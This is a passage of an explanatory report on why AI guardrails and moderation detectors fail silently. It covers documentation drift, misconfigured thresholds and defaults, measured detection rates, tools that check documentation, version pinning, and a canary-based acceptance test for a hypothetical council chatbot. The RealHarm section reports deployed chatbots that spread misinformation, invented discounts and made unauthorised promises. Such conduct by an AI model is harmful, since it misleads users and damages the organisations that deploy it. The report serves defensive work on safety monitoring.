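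Even a complete record may not identify what the testers used. If it lists the detector as `omni-moderation-latest`, nobody can tell a year later which model that was. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend adding the date of scoring, which narrows down the possible versions, and releasing the model's outputs so that others can rescore them.

They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a small control set of texts and rescore it each time they add a new model. If the control scores have changed, the detector has changed too, and the maintainers need to rescore every earlier model before comparing it with the new one. This catches unannounced updates. It works only while the service is running, so maintainers of benchmarks that still depend on Perspective have until the end of December to rescore their old results.

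## How common misconfiguration is and how much of it documentation explains

The cases described so far show that these faults occur, but not how common they are. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have measured how often integrators misconfigure guardrails because of the documentation, and there does not seem to be a good estimate of how often they misconfigure them for any reason.

Such a study would be difficult because most applications with guardrails are private. A configuration file also shows what somebody set but not what they intended, so a filter that is off could be a mistake or a decision. Even when the setting is an obvious mistake, the file does not show which documentation page, if any, the integrator had read. The nearest evidence comes from research on similar software, and each study measures something slightly different.

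### Misuse of machine-learning cloud services

A hosted guardrail works much like other cloud services that recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech or judge the mood of a text. Wan, Liu and colleagues, in *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?*, examined 360 open-source applications that used such services from Google or Amazon, as the code stood in August 2020. They left out toy projects, read the code by hand and ran tests to confirm that each suspected misuse made the application worse. About 69 per cent of the applications had at least one misuse. (The paper gives both 247 and 249 applications, and its abstract rounds the share up to 70 per cent.)

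The researchers sorted the misuses into eight patterns:

| Pattern | Applications affected, of those it could apply to | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the wrong service | 6 of 52, 5 of 57 and 4 of 86, for three pairs of similar services | Wrong results |
| Misreading the output | 24 of 62 | Wrong results |
| Not checking the input | 206 of 360 | Crashes |
| Waiting idly for a slow asynchronous service | 7 of 9 | Delay |
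| Not using parallel versions | 18 of 20 | Delay |
| Making unnecessary calls | 15 of 60 for speech, 3 of 120 for images | Delay and cost |
| Sending images at needlessly high resolution | 106 of 120 | Delay |
| Sending many very short inputs | Up to 6 | Cost |

The 69 per cent figure depends heavily on the 206 applications that neither checked their input nor handled the resulting error, so an oversized photograph could crash them. A misconfigured guardrail more often gives a wrong result without an error. The two patterns that cause such silent failures, calling the wrong service and misreading the output, affected at most 39 of the 360 applications, or 11 per cent.

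Misreading was much more common among applications that used a service with confusing output. Google's sentiment service returns a score from −1 to 1, which shows whether a text is negative or positive, and a magnitude from 0 upwards, which shows how strong the emotion is. Google's documentation told developers to use both and to treat the text as neutral if either was close to zero. Of the 62 applications that used the service, 24 did not follow this rule. JournalBot, a diary application, checked only whether the score was below 0, so a user who had written a neutral entry could get a sympathetic message. Wan and colleagues wrote a program to detect the same mistake, and it flagged 360 of 975 Python applications (37 per cent). They checked 30 of these by hand, and only one was a false alarm.

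Two of the misuses affected applications that were themselves detectors. Phoenix was supposed to spot fire in photographs and warn people, but it used a service that labels the whole image instead of one that labels each object, so it would probably have missed small flames. Potty-Pot listened for offensive language by recording five seconds of sound, then spending about five seconds processing it before recording again. Wan and colleagues count this as a performance problem, but in a filter it is also a gap in protection, because the application would have checked only about half of what someone said if they kept talking.

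Wan and colleagues attribute the misuses to developers' misunderstanding of what the services do, what input they need, and how accuracy, speed and cost trade off. They inferred this from the code and manuals, although some developers confirmed the reported bugs. The documentation varied in quality. Google had documented the sentiment rule and recommended an image size, though most applications ignored the recommended size. But it had not clearly explained that its ordinary text detector was much worse on long documents than its document detector. In the researchers' test on handwritten paragraphs, the ordinary detector had an error rate of about 18 per cent, while the document detector made almost no mistakes.

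More developers broke the documented sentiment rule (24 of 62) than chose the wrong text detector (6 of 52). The comparison is crude because one mistake may be easier to make than the other, but it suggests that stating a rule correctly somewhere in the documentation often doesn't stop developers from breaking it.

### The causes that practitioners name

Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb (2025), in *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses*, asked 50 practitioners why people misuse ML cloud services. The most common reason, named by 58 per cent, was lack of understanding of what the services can do. Lack of documentation and poor awareness of best practices were named by 50 per cent each, poor code review by 44 per cent and tight deadlines by 34 per cent. Thirty per cent named the rapid evolution of the services, which is the closest of these reasons to documentation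 drift.

These figures do not show what share of misuses each cause accounts for. Respondents could choose several reasons from a list the researchers supplied, and they were answering about misuse in general. The reasons also overlap, because a developer without documentation will often lack understanding too. Only 12 per cent of the 421 people invited completed the survey. In Dietrich and colleagues' survey of system operators about security mistakes, poor vendor documentation ranked lower, fourth of six system-related causes.

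Ben Amor and colleagues also looked for misuses in public code. Of the 377 repositories they sampled, only 87 were real projects that used a machine-learning cloud service. In those they found 290 misuses of 20 kinds, an average of more than three per project. Many of the 20 kinds, such as failing to run training experiments in parallel, waste time or money and have no equivalent in a guardrail.

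Two kinds of misuse matter for guardrails. Four-fifths of the respondents agreed that misinterpreting a service's output was a misuse, and 82 per cent of those had encountered it in at least some projects. Poor handling of request limits was the misuse that respondents most often met in the majority of their projects (31 per cent), and Ben Amor and colleagues suggest that poor documentation of the limits may be the cause. If Eastmere's chatbot exceeded its moderation service's limit on a busy morning, the service would delay or reject some checks, and residents would be protected only if the application failed closed.

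### Applications built on language models

Wan and colleagues studied applications that are older than today's chatbots. More recently, in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with document retrieval. They found more than three types of integration defect in 77 per cent of them. One difficulty they list for developers is the lack of interface specifications, which state precisely what a component accepts and returns. But the 77 per cent figure covers all the defects, including those that a specification would not have prevented.

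In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) searched 692 open-source projects for nine "smells", coding habits that may cause trouble without being bugs, and found at least one in 73.5 per cent of the projects. Two of the smells, failing to pin the model's version and leaving the temperature unset, can change how a language model performs as a detector. In a hand-checked sample, the search tool found 71.8 per cent of the smells, and 91.3 per cent of its reports were correct. But a smell need not do any harm, since a developer who leaves the temperature unset may be happy with the default.

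The figures of 69, 73.5 and 77 per cent measure different things. Wan and colleagues counted confirmed misuses, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues counted risky habits, and Shao and colleagues counted applications with more than three types of defect, so the figures do not show that about three-quarters of guardrails are misconfigured.

### Why crash rates do not apply to guardrails

Developers easily notice a misuse that crashes the program. *Demystifying API misuses in deep learning applications* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 143 misuses from 39 popular projects that use TensorFlow. Of these, 132 (92.3 per cent) stopped the program with an error. The other 11 leaked memory, slowed the program down or let parallel processes interfere with each other. The paper's list of symptoms has no category for a program that runs normally but gives the wrong answer.

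The way they collected the misuses probably explains much of this. They started with past code changes whose descriptions contained words such as "bug", "error", "crash" or "fix", so somebody had already noticed and repaired every misuse in the collection. Suppose developers make 1,000 mistakes that crash the program and 1,000 that are silent. They repair 900 of the crashing mistakes but only 75 of the silent ones. A researcher who studies the repairs will find that 900 of 975 mistakes, or 92.3 per cent, caused a crash, even though 925 of the 1,025 mistakes still in the software are silent.

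More generally, if a share *q* of all mistakes cause crashes, and developers repair a share *f* of those and a share *g* of the silent ones, the share of crashes among the repairs is

*qf* / (*qf* + (1 − *q*)*g*)

A researcher who knows only this result cannot work out *q* without also knowing how often developers repair each kind.

Guardrails are also less likely to crash than TensorFlow programs. In TensorFlow, arrays of numbers must have matching types and shapes, and a mismatch usually stops the calculation. A guardrail with the wrong threshold still returns a valid decision. The broken guardrails that passed ordinary functional checks in Liao's canary tests did too.

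Yang and colleagues also excluded errors caused by changes between versions of a library, which they treat as a separate maintenance problem. If an integrator followed an old tutorial and used a setting that no longer existed, they would not count the resulting error. Their study leaves out much of the damage documentation drift would cause.

They then tested whether four static analysers, tools that examine code without running it, could detect the 143 misuses. All four missed 137 of them (95.8 per cent). The analysers were general-purpose Python tools, because the researchers found no detector designed for API misuse in Python. The program that Wan and colleagues wrote for the sentiment mistake did much better because it looked for one known error. So developers cannot rely on an ordinary code checker to find a misconfigured guardrail, but a checker written for a particular guardrail might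 work well. Even that checker would have difficulty detecting a badly chosen threshold, because 0.95 and 0.5 are both valid values.

Counting forum questions has the same weakness as counting repairs, because a silent failure rarely prompts a question. *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) classified 2,364 posts from OpenAI's developer forum. API problems made up 22.9 per cent of the challenges, including 6.7 per cent about parameters and usage. The paper recommends clearer documentation of what parameter values do. Only about 9 per cent of posts had an accepted answer.

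### Failures reported by users of open models

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of causes, and covers models that people run on their own machines. It examined 705 failures that users reported in the official repositories of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen before late April 2025. About 45 per cent came from the environment, such as incompatible library versions or too little memory, and about 25 per cent from the user's configuration or usage. Integrators who run an open-weight guard model such as Llama Guard use much of the same software, so they can expect similar problems.

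Crashes made up 61.1 per cent of the reports, but Yu and colleagues also give the causes separately for the 239 cases in which the model ran and behaved incorrectly, usually by producing bad text:

| Cause | Crashes (431) | Incorrect behaviour (239) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 227 (53%) | 69 (29%) |
| User's configuration or usage | 104 (24%) | 70 (29%) |
| Software defects | 35 (8%) | 63 (26%) |
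| Damaged files or numerical problems | 46 (11%) | 37 (15%) |
| Unknown | 19 (4%) | 0 |

Software defects caused 8 per cent of the crashes but 26 per cent of the incorrect behaviour. Many of these defects were in the code that prepares text for the model, including the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Of 51 such defects, 41 led to incorrect behaviour and 10 to a crash. Guard models depend on these markers too. Users of a chat model can at least see garbled text, but when a guard model wrongly answers "safe", the answer looks the same as a correct one.

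Yu and colleagues have no category for documentation. If a model crashes because a user set the wrong maximum text length, they class the failure as a configuration fault, whether the instructions gave the wrong value or the user overlooked the right one. They also excluded general questions about usage, which might have revealed gaps in the documentation. Documentation's share of the failures could therefore be higher or lower than 25 per cent. It could be higher because missing version requirements could have caused some of the environment faults, and lower because many users probably made mistakes that the documentation had warned them about.

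### Harm that working guardrails miss

A rival explanation for why guardrails let harm through is that detectors may be too weak to catch most of it, even with perfect documentation and settings.

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with real incidents. They reviewed more than 700 reports and kept 68 well-documented conversations in which a chatbot had harmed the organisation that deployed it, usually by damaging its reputation. They rewrote the chatbot's replies to make a corrected version of each conversation, then ran both sets through ten moderation systems. They set up the systems themselves and turned on a separate detector for prompt injection or jailbreaks where one was available.

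For systems that could follow a conversation, the researchers replayed each one turn by turn. For the others, they submitted each message separately and counted a harmful conversation as detected if the system flagged any message, including the user's. This rule is generous because a system could get credit for flagging a hostile question even if it missed the chatbot's bad answer.

| System | Harmful conversations detected, of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, of 68 |
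|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective API | 7 (10%) | 0 |

The paper's "false positive rates" are easy to misread. The 40 per cent it reports for LLM Guard is the share of the system's flags that were wrong (35 of 87). The usual measure is the share of harmless conversations that were flagged, which is 51 per cent (35 of 68).

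Six of the ten systems detected fewer than half of the harmful conversations, so many failures can occur without misconfiguration. But a detector can also score low because it was not designed for some of the harms tested. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, and others involved unauthorised promises or replies that embarrassed the company. OpenAI's service has categories for content such as threats and harassment, but none for a chatbot that invents a discount. An integrator who relied on it to catch invented discounts would have chosen the wrong tool, and an accurate list of its categories could have prevented that.

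Le Jeune and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models as moderators. GPT-4o detected 61 of the 68 conversations with 5 false alarms, Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected 60 with 3, and Gemini 1.5 Pro detected 51 with 2. These models received the whole conversation and a list of hazards that the researchers had drawn up from the same set of incidents. Part of their advantage over Llama Guard may come from better instructions, and writing those instructions is a form of configuration. Testing Llama Guard with the researchers' list, and GPT-4o with Llama Guard's standard list, would show how much the instructions contributed.

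Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76 per cent of the incidents they reviewed to flaws in the model, 15 per cent to deliberate abuse and 9 per cent to technical flaws. These are causes of the chatbots' misbehaviour, not reasons why no guardrail stopped it, so the 9 per cent is not an estimate of misconfiguration. They warn against using their small, publicly reported sample as a quantitative benchmark. For a system that detected half of the conversations, the rate could vary from roughly 38 to 62 per cent by chance alone. The detectors also date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

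### Separating the four causes

A harmful message can get past a guardrail because the detector is weak, because a software defect loses the detector's result, because the integrator chose a wrong setting, or because the documentation led the integrator to choose it. The importance of configuration depends on how good the detector is. Suppose that a configuration mistake has turned off the guardrail in one in ten applications, and that all the applications receive similar messages. Of every 1,000 harmful messages:

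| Share the detector catches when on | Missed because the detector is weak | Missed only because the guardrail is off | Configuration's share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 880 | 12 | 1% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Correcting a detector's settings removes almost none of the misses if the detector catches 12 per cent of harmful messages, but nearly half if it catches 90 per cent. The one-in-ten rate of misconfiguration behind these figures is invented, but the pattern holds for any rate. The RealHarm results therefore support the rival explanation for the broad range of harms in that test. They are weaker evidence about harms that a detector was built to catch, and configuration will account for a growing share of the misses as detectors improve.

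It is harder to estimate how much software defects contribute. Liao's 18 cases show that defects can disable a guardrail, and the failures Yu and colleagues studied suggest that defects matter more when nothing crashes, but neither study gives a rate for guardrails in use.

Integrator error and bad documentation are the hardest causes to separate, because one failure can have both. The developer of JournalBot could have avoided the mistake by reading Google's page more carefully, and Google could have prevented it by returning the word "neutral" along with the two numbers. Since either change would have been enough, the shares of failures that different remedies could prevent may add up to more than 100 per cent. When 37 per cent of applications contain the same mistake, carelessness alone does not explain it. Something the developers had in common, such as a confusing output or an example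 that many of them copied, probably made the mistake easy.

An audit of working applications could separate most of the causes of missed messages. Researchers would send the same test messages to each application as they found it, then again after correcting its settings, and finally straight to the detector. Any improvement after the correction would be due to configuration. If the detector caught messages that the corrected application let through, the problem would be in the software connecting the two. Any messages the detector missed when tested directly would be due to the detector itself.

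To find out how much documentation contributes to misconfiguration, researchers would compare each wrong setting with the documentation from when someone chose it, and ask that person what they had read. They could then tell whether the documentation was wrong, didn't cover the setting, or was correct but unread. Teams that agreed to such an audit would probably be more careful than most, so it would tend to underestimate the problem.

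An experiment would give stronger evidence of cause and effect. Researchers could randomly assign developers to use either the existing documentation or a corrected version, then test the guardrails they installed. Acar and colleagues did something similar when they assigned 54 Android developers to different sources of advice. The documentation experiment would need more developers, about 80 in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in misconfiguration from 40 to 20 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

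Searching public code would be much cheaper. A program like the one Wan and colleagues wrote could count the public projects that use a current Gemini model and, like Google's sample code, set only the hate speech filter. Researchers could then ask the developers whether they knew the other filters were off.

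## How drift can be detected and misconfiguration prevented

Tool makers and integrators can prevent many of these mistakes without knowing how common they are. Makers control the documentation, the defaults and the format of the results. Integrators usually control none of these, but they can pin the version they use, record their settings and test the finished application.

### Examples, reference pages and changelogs

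Developers can run every example in the documentation as an automated test each time the code changes. If someone renames a setting, the test fails before a reader copies the old name. Running instructions can also reveal errors that reading misses. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) compared several AI tools that look for errors in documentation. Mini-SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent that can run commands, found 34 errors that two rival tools missed, 22 of which were invalid instructions, such as commands that fail.

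But an example can run and still be unsafe. OpenAI's Ruby example for moderating a reply prints whatever comes back, even an error. A test would catch this only if it simulated a failed moderation step and required the example to stop. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI added a check for a missing moderation result to its JavaScript example, but the Ruby example still had no checks.

Makers can also generate reference pages from the code, so that the names and defaults match the software. This prevents the simplest kind of drift, but it also copies anything out of date in the source. OpenAI's *Moderations*, a reference page that looks generated, lists `text-moderation-latest` among the permitted model names. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut that model down in October 2025.

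NVIDIA publishes versioned documentation for NeMo Guardrails, so developers who still use version 0.21.0 can read about the default rule that applied to it. This helps only if links lead to the documentation for that version. The user whose chatbot blocked its own reply to "Hi" had followed links to the "latest" documentation. A hosted service has no installed version that users can match to the documentation, so its provider would have to date each page and name the model that the page describes.

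When a default changes, the changelog entry should give the old value, the new value, the versions affected and the setting that restores the old behaviour. For Gemini, it could have read: "Harassment filter: default changes from medium to Off for new models. To keep the old behaviour, set `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE`." Makers could also publish these facts in a form that programs can read, as OpenAI already does for retirements with its `shutdown_date` field. A similar list of defaults would let Eastmere's developers automatically stop an upgrade that changes a safety default.

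These practices are cheap and sensible, but no study appears to have measured whether they reduce the misconfiguration of guardrails.

### How a checker compares a code change with the documentation

Simply asking a language model whether documentation matches code produces too many alarms. In tests for *DocPrism* (2025), a model asked this way flagged more than 90 per cent of functions, partly because it counted details that documentation normally leaves out as inconsistencies. DocPrism instead concentrates on incorrect statements. *DocPrism* estimates that at least 11 per cent of the code-documentation pairs it studied contain an error.

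READU, the tool that Baek and colleagues built, narrows the question further by looking at one commit, or saved change to a project, at a time:

1. A language model reads the change and discards it if it is unlikely to make any documentation wrong. Changes that edit a documentation file skip this step and always go through.
2. Two AI agents look for contradictions. One compares the documentation with the project's code, settings and other pages. The other compares it with outside facts, for example by opening links or looking up the current version of a package.
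3. A further model call removes duplicates, speculation and problems that existed before the change.
4. An agent drafts a correction for each alert that remains.

One error READU found was an outdated default in a README, which gave a fixed setting of 30 steps for generating an image when the program's default was 9. The documented default for a guardrail's threshold could go out of date in the same way.

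Baek and colleagues ran READU on the 1,000 most recent commits in each of six popular projects, including Linux and TensorFlow. It raised 325 alerts, of which the researchers judged 244 (75 per cent) correct. On average, each commit took less than a minute to check and cost less than a cent. Of the 244 errors, 228 (93 per cent) were outside the project's main README, so a tool that checked only that file would have missed them.

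Some of the 81 false alarms would still be useful. In 32 of them, READU found a plausible inconsistency that was older than the commit, and counting these as correct would raise its precision to 85 per cent. Another 14 concerned pages that their writers never meant to be complete. Results also varied between projects. For React, a library for building web pages, 11 of the 14 alerts were false.

The maintainers of Linux, Spring Boot and TensorFlow confirmed all 44 errors the researchers reported to them. But 195 of the 244 errors were in Ollama and AutoGPT, two AI projects whose maintainers had not yet responded to any of the 18 errors reported to them. The precision figure for the projects most like AI safety tools is therefore based on the researchers' own judgement.

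Baek and colleagues did not measure how many errors READU missed in total, but their comparison with other tools suggests that it missed many. Codex Review, a general tool for reviewing code changes, found 64 errors in the same commits. READU and Mini-SWE-agent both missed 44 of these, so READU found at most 20. About half of the 44 were just typos or formatting errors, but READU also missed at least 34 of the 63 errors that Mini-SWE-agent found.

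READU has gaps that matter for guardrails. It runs only when somebody changes the project, so it would not detect OpenAI replacing the model behind `omni-moderation-latest`. It checks READMEs, installation guides and documentation folders, but not a changelog or `AGENTS.md` file in the project's main folder, or pages on a separate website. None of the six projects is a safety tool.

Its repair step also tends to change the documentation rather than the code. The researchers judged 217 of the 244 corrections to be right, but a guardrail's code may be what needs fixing. In the Drupal case, changing the recipe's documentation to match the code would have made it accurate but left the replies unprotected. A person therefore has to decide whether the documentation or the code is wrong.

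*CASCADE* (2026) describes a tool that tests code against its documentation. A language model uses a function's description to write tests and a second version of the function. If the real code fails a test that the second version passes, the test is probably sound and the real code probably doesn't match its description. The tool's precision was 88 per cent, and it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the consistent cases. It also found 13 new inconsistencies in widely used projects, and maintainers fixed 10 of them. This approach suits a function with an exact answer, such as a parser that turns "unsafe" into a block, but it is harder to apply to a claim that a detector recognises harassment.

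### DocSync and the support queue at Amazon

DocSync, by Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, updates the description of a single function. It ignores changes that cannot affect the description, such as new spacing. For other changes, it extracts the function's name and parameters from the code, retrieves related documentation and uses a small language model to draft a new description. A second model call, the critic, compares the draft with the code and either accepts it or explains what is wrong. After a set number of attempts, DocSync returns the draft even if the critic has not accepted it.

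Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy tested this on 32 Python functions. An AI judge rated the results 3.44 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.91 for an older model and 4.13 for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the critic, the average was 3.25, a difference too small to mean much with 32 functions.

The test was also easier than repairing drift, because the researchers simulated an outdated description by cutting a correct one down to its first sentence, which left it incomplete but not false. The results therefore don't show whether DocSync would detect that a delay is now in milliseconds. DocSync does not run the examples in the documentation, and some of its drafts contained invented details, such as a timeout parameter. An invented timeout in a guardrail's documentation could be worse than a missing one, because developers might rely on it.

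Masoero describes a system that uses support tickets to find gaps in documentation. For each ticket, an AI agent drafts an answer using only the documentation, and a human engineer writes the real answer. If the engineer supplies a fact that the documentation lacks, the system records a gap and drafts a correction, which a person must approve. In 43 days at Amazon, the system processed 499 tickets and recorded 92 gaps. In more than 90 per cent of these, the documentation was missing rather than outdated.

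Masoero then had the agent answer 35 of the tickets again using the repaired documentation. AI judges preferred the new answer in 25 cases (71 per cent), with a margin of error from 55 to 84 per cent. This shows that the repairs helped with the questions that had revealed the gaps, but Masoero did not test new questions on the same subjects. Masoero also did not measure how long people spent reviewing the drafts, so it is unclear whether the system saved any work.

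The part of Masoero's system designed to catch silent changes found nothing. It used a list linking 21 documents to the code they described, and asked a language model whether each change made any of them outdated. It could not detect changes to code that was missing from the list, and a guardrail maker could not rely on tickets to reveal such changes either. Another of Masoero's agents, which generates questions that no user has asked, found six gaps and may be more useful here. A guardrail maker could use such an agent to ask what happens to a message when the check times out.

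Neither DocSync nor Masoero's system has a published test on a safety tool.

### Interfaces that leave less room for mistakes

Checkers improve the documentation, but many developers will not read it. A tool's maker can also design the interface to allow fewer mistakes. The best evidence for this approach comes from encryption, where a misconfigured program also appears to work normally.

In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues had 256 Python developers complete short tasks with one of five encryption libraries. Three of the libraries, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, were designed for ease of use. Working solutions to the simpler tasks had 11 to 25 times higher odds of being secure with these three than with PyCrypto, the most popular of the five. Developers made fewer bad choices because these libraries gave them fewer options. On the harder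 tasks, cryptography.io lost almost all of its advantage, probably because developers had to use a lower layer of the library that exposed more settings.

Developers who received Keyczar were much more likely to give up than those who received PyCrypto. Those who persisted with Keyczar may have been more careful or more skilled, which could explain part of the difference.

Keyczar's simple interface did not make up for its documentation, which participants called "awful", and only 13.7 per cent of the harder tasks attempted with it produced working code. Pasting in code roughly tripled the odds of a working solution, but the solution was not always secure. Eleven participants who used PyCrypto chose DES, an insecure cipher, although Acar and colleagues report that the library's documentation discouraged it. The first search results for PyCrypto contained examples with DES, and nine of the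 11 named posts with insecure code among their sources.

In 78 of 396 tasks (about 20 per cent), developers believed that an insecure solution was secure, so they would have had no reason to go back and check it.

A maker who cannot redesign an old interface can add warnings to it. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) modified PyCrypto to print a warning whenever a program used a weak cipher or setting. The warning showed the faulty line of code, the risk, a secure replacement to paste in and a way to turn the warning off. In an experiment with 53 developers, 73 per cent of those who saw the warning fixed their code. Gorski and colleagues also found that PyCrypto's documentation described DES as secure, although Acar and colleagues had reported the opposite. The documentation may have changed or contradicted itself, and a warning in the software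 avoids both problems.

DataRobot's software could likewise print "This check measures toxicity but will never block anything" at startup when a check has no `intervention` block. DES encryption is always weak, but a team may have a good reason to measure without blocking, so the team would need a way to turn the warning off with a setting that stays visible in the configuration. The warning would also need to appear where a person will see it, since a message in a server's log is easier to miss than one in a developer's terminal.

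Some products already ask developers what should happen when a check cannot run, which is the most important choice. The setup form in API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, a guide to a gateway that sits between an application and its models, has an "If the check cannot run" field, which the guide tells developers to keep on "Block the request (safer)". NVIDIA's `RailOutcome` requires the author of a check to state the decision explicitly. However, API7's sample configuration checks only the input and uses the moving name `omni-moderation-latest`, so a developer who copies it unchanged will have no check on the chatbot's replies and no fixed detector version.

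Nobody appears to have repeated these encryption experiments with guardrails. A maker could run a small version by asking a few developers to install the product from its documentation and then testing the resulting setups. The developers should write the code themselves, because Fulton, Lewis and colleagues found that asking programmers to read or fix existing code revealed fewer problems with encryption libraries and their documentation than asking them to write code.

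### Pinning a version and tuning the threshold again

Integrators can protect themselves from unannounced changes by pinning versions. Eastmere's developers should request `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, not `omni-moderation-latest`, and pin the version of any guardrail library. They should also set every safety value explicitly, even where it matches the current default, so that an upgrade can't turn a filter off by changing the default. With Gemini, that means setting a threshold for every adjustable filter.

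The developers should record each threshold together with the detector version they chose it for. For Eastmere, the record might look like this:

```
detector:   omni-moderation-2024-09-26
thresholds: violence 0.70, harassment 0.60
timeout:    5 seconds, then block
tuned on:   2,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages
result:     20 harmless blocked, 40 harmful missed
date:       3 December 2026
```

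An application pinned to one model version doesn't get corrections or new harm categories until somebody moves it to a newer version, and providers of hosted models eventually retire every version. On 28 April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would retire `text-moderation-007`, and it shut the model down six months later. The names `text-moderation-stable` and `text-moderation-latest` stopped working the same day, so developers who hadn't pinned a version also had to change their code.

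OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster change. Preview models are a poor choice for a guardrail because OpenAI can retire them with about two weeks' notice.

Pinned model names in documentation also stop working when the provider retires the model. NVIDIA's sample configuration for version 0.20.0 of NeMo Guardrails uses `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 28 September 2026. One of HELM Safety's judges, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, was due to follow on 23 October. Anyone repeating that evaluation knows which model to use but can no longer get it through OpenAI's standard service.

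For a detector with a tuned threshold, pinning is usually still worthwhile because the developers can choose when to switch and test the new version first. OpenAI advises sending representative requests to both models before switching. At Eastmere, the developers would score their 2,100 labelled messages with the old and new detectors, then choose a threshold for the new one that again blocks about 20 of the harmless messages. If the new detector misses more than 40 of the harmful messages at that threshold, they have a reason to delay the switch.

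With only 100 harmful messages, the miss rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But both detectors score the same messages, so the developers can read every message on which the decisions differ, and may learn more from those than from the two percentages. They should repeat the test after changing a guard model's prompt, and whenever the kind of messages residents send changes noticeably.

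Privacy rules may prevent the developers from reading real messages. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests a partial solution in which a second model sees each message and the guardrail's decision, and predicts whether the decision was right. The paper evaluates this approach on 13 public datasets, each time using labelled examples only from the other 12. IBM's Granite Guardian was right 58 per cent of the time on average, so a baseline that always predicted it was right would have been 58 per cent accurate. The best version of the second model was 84 per cent accurate and beat the baseline on 11 of the 13 datasets. With another guardrail, Qwen3Guard, the same version beat the baseline on only six.

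This is one of the few methods here that researchers have tested on guard models. It could warn Eastmere that a guardrail had become less accurate, but Faulkner and colleagues found that the second model's probabilities can also become less reliable on new data. The council would still need some labelled messages to set a threshold, perhaps written by staff or provided by consenting residents.

### An acceptance test for Eastmere

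An application may not act on its configuration file, even when the file is correct. Before launch, Eastmere's developers can test this by sending a harmless marker, `EASTMERE-TEST`, along each path, as in Liao's canary tests. They first add a rule to each guardrail that blocks any text containing the marker. They also write a stand-in for the chatbot's model that returns fixed replies, and a stand-in for the detector that responds too slowly.

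| Path | What the developers do | Expected action | Evidence to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Send a message containing `EASTMERE-TEST-1` | The model never receives it | The block decision, and no matching request in the model's log |
| Output | Ask about parking and have the stand-in model reply with `EASTMERE-TEST-2` | The resident sees a standard notice instead | A pass for the input, a block for the output and the text displayed |
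| Streamed reply | Have the stand-in model send `EASTMERE-TEST-3` in two pieces | The browser never shows the whole marker | A recording of the screen, with the time of the decision |
| Tool call | Have the stand-in model ask the permit search tool to look up `EASTMERE-TEST-4` | The tool does not run | The block decision, and no entry in the tool's own log |
| Timeout | Send an ordinary question while the stand-in detector waits past the time limit | The chatbot withholds the answer and gives the council's phone number | An entry marked "not examined", with the time taken |

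The log should also record the detector's version and the threshold for each decision. The timeout row assumes that Eastmere has chosen to fail closed. A team that prefers to fail open can run the same test with the opposite expected action, but should still require the "not examined" entry.

The stand-in model lets the developers test the output guardrail separately from the input guardrail. If they asked the real model to repeat `EASTMERE-TEST-2`, the marker would appear in the question, the input guardrail would block it and the output guardrail would never run. The streaming test splits the marker because a guardrail that checks each piece separately would miss it. This test needs a recording because an application might show the text and then delete it, leaving a final screen that looks correct.

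Each of the first four tests also needs a control that repeats the same steps without the marker, and the chatbot should answer it normally. Without these controls, a chatbot that blocked everything would pass. The control for the timeout test is the same question with a detector that responds on time.

Developers should put another marker in the result that a tool returns. If they use OpenAI's built-in moderation, they should expect a marker in a tool's description to get through, because the service does not check descriptions. Recording this outcome lets the next developer see that the gap is already known.

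These markers test the connections between components but not the real detector, which can't be expected to flag a made-up code. The developers should therefore also send a few plainly harmful messages for each category to the pinned detector, using the real thresholds. These messages would reveal that a Gemini filter was off, which the marker rule would not. The tests should also check what the resident sees. For example, a test should expect a message about suicide to produce the crisis line number, so that it would fail if Llama Guard's category codes changed.

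Makers can help by providing an official test input. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* included a string that developers could send to Claude to test how their application handled a refusal. By November 2026, Anthropic had removed the string from the page, so teams whose tests depend on it should confirm that it still works. The newer version warns that a refusal returns HTTP status code 200, the usual code for a successful response. Monitoring that counts only errors will miss refusals, so logs need to include the reason the model stopped.

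Eastmere should run the whole test after every change to the code, model, prompt or settings. It should also run the harmful examples every day, to catch changes a provider makes to a hosted service.

Liao counted only defects that a canary test could reveal, so the study does not show how many others such a test would miss. No one has measured how much a routine test like this one reduces harm to users of a live application. This test would have caught Drupal's unchecked replies and DataRobot's permissive timeout, and most of it requires only a few stand-ins and a log that the developers need anyway.

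## Who is responsible for accurate instructions

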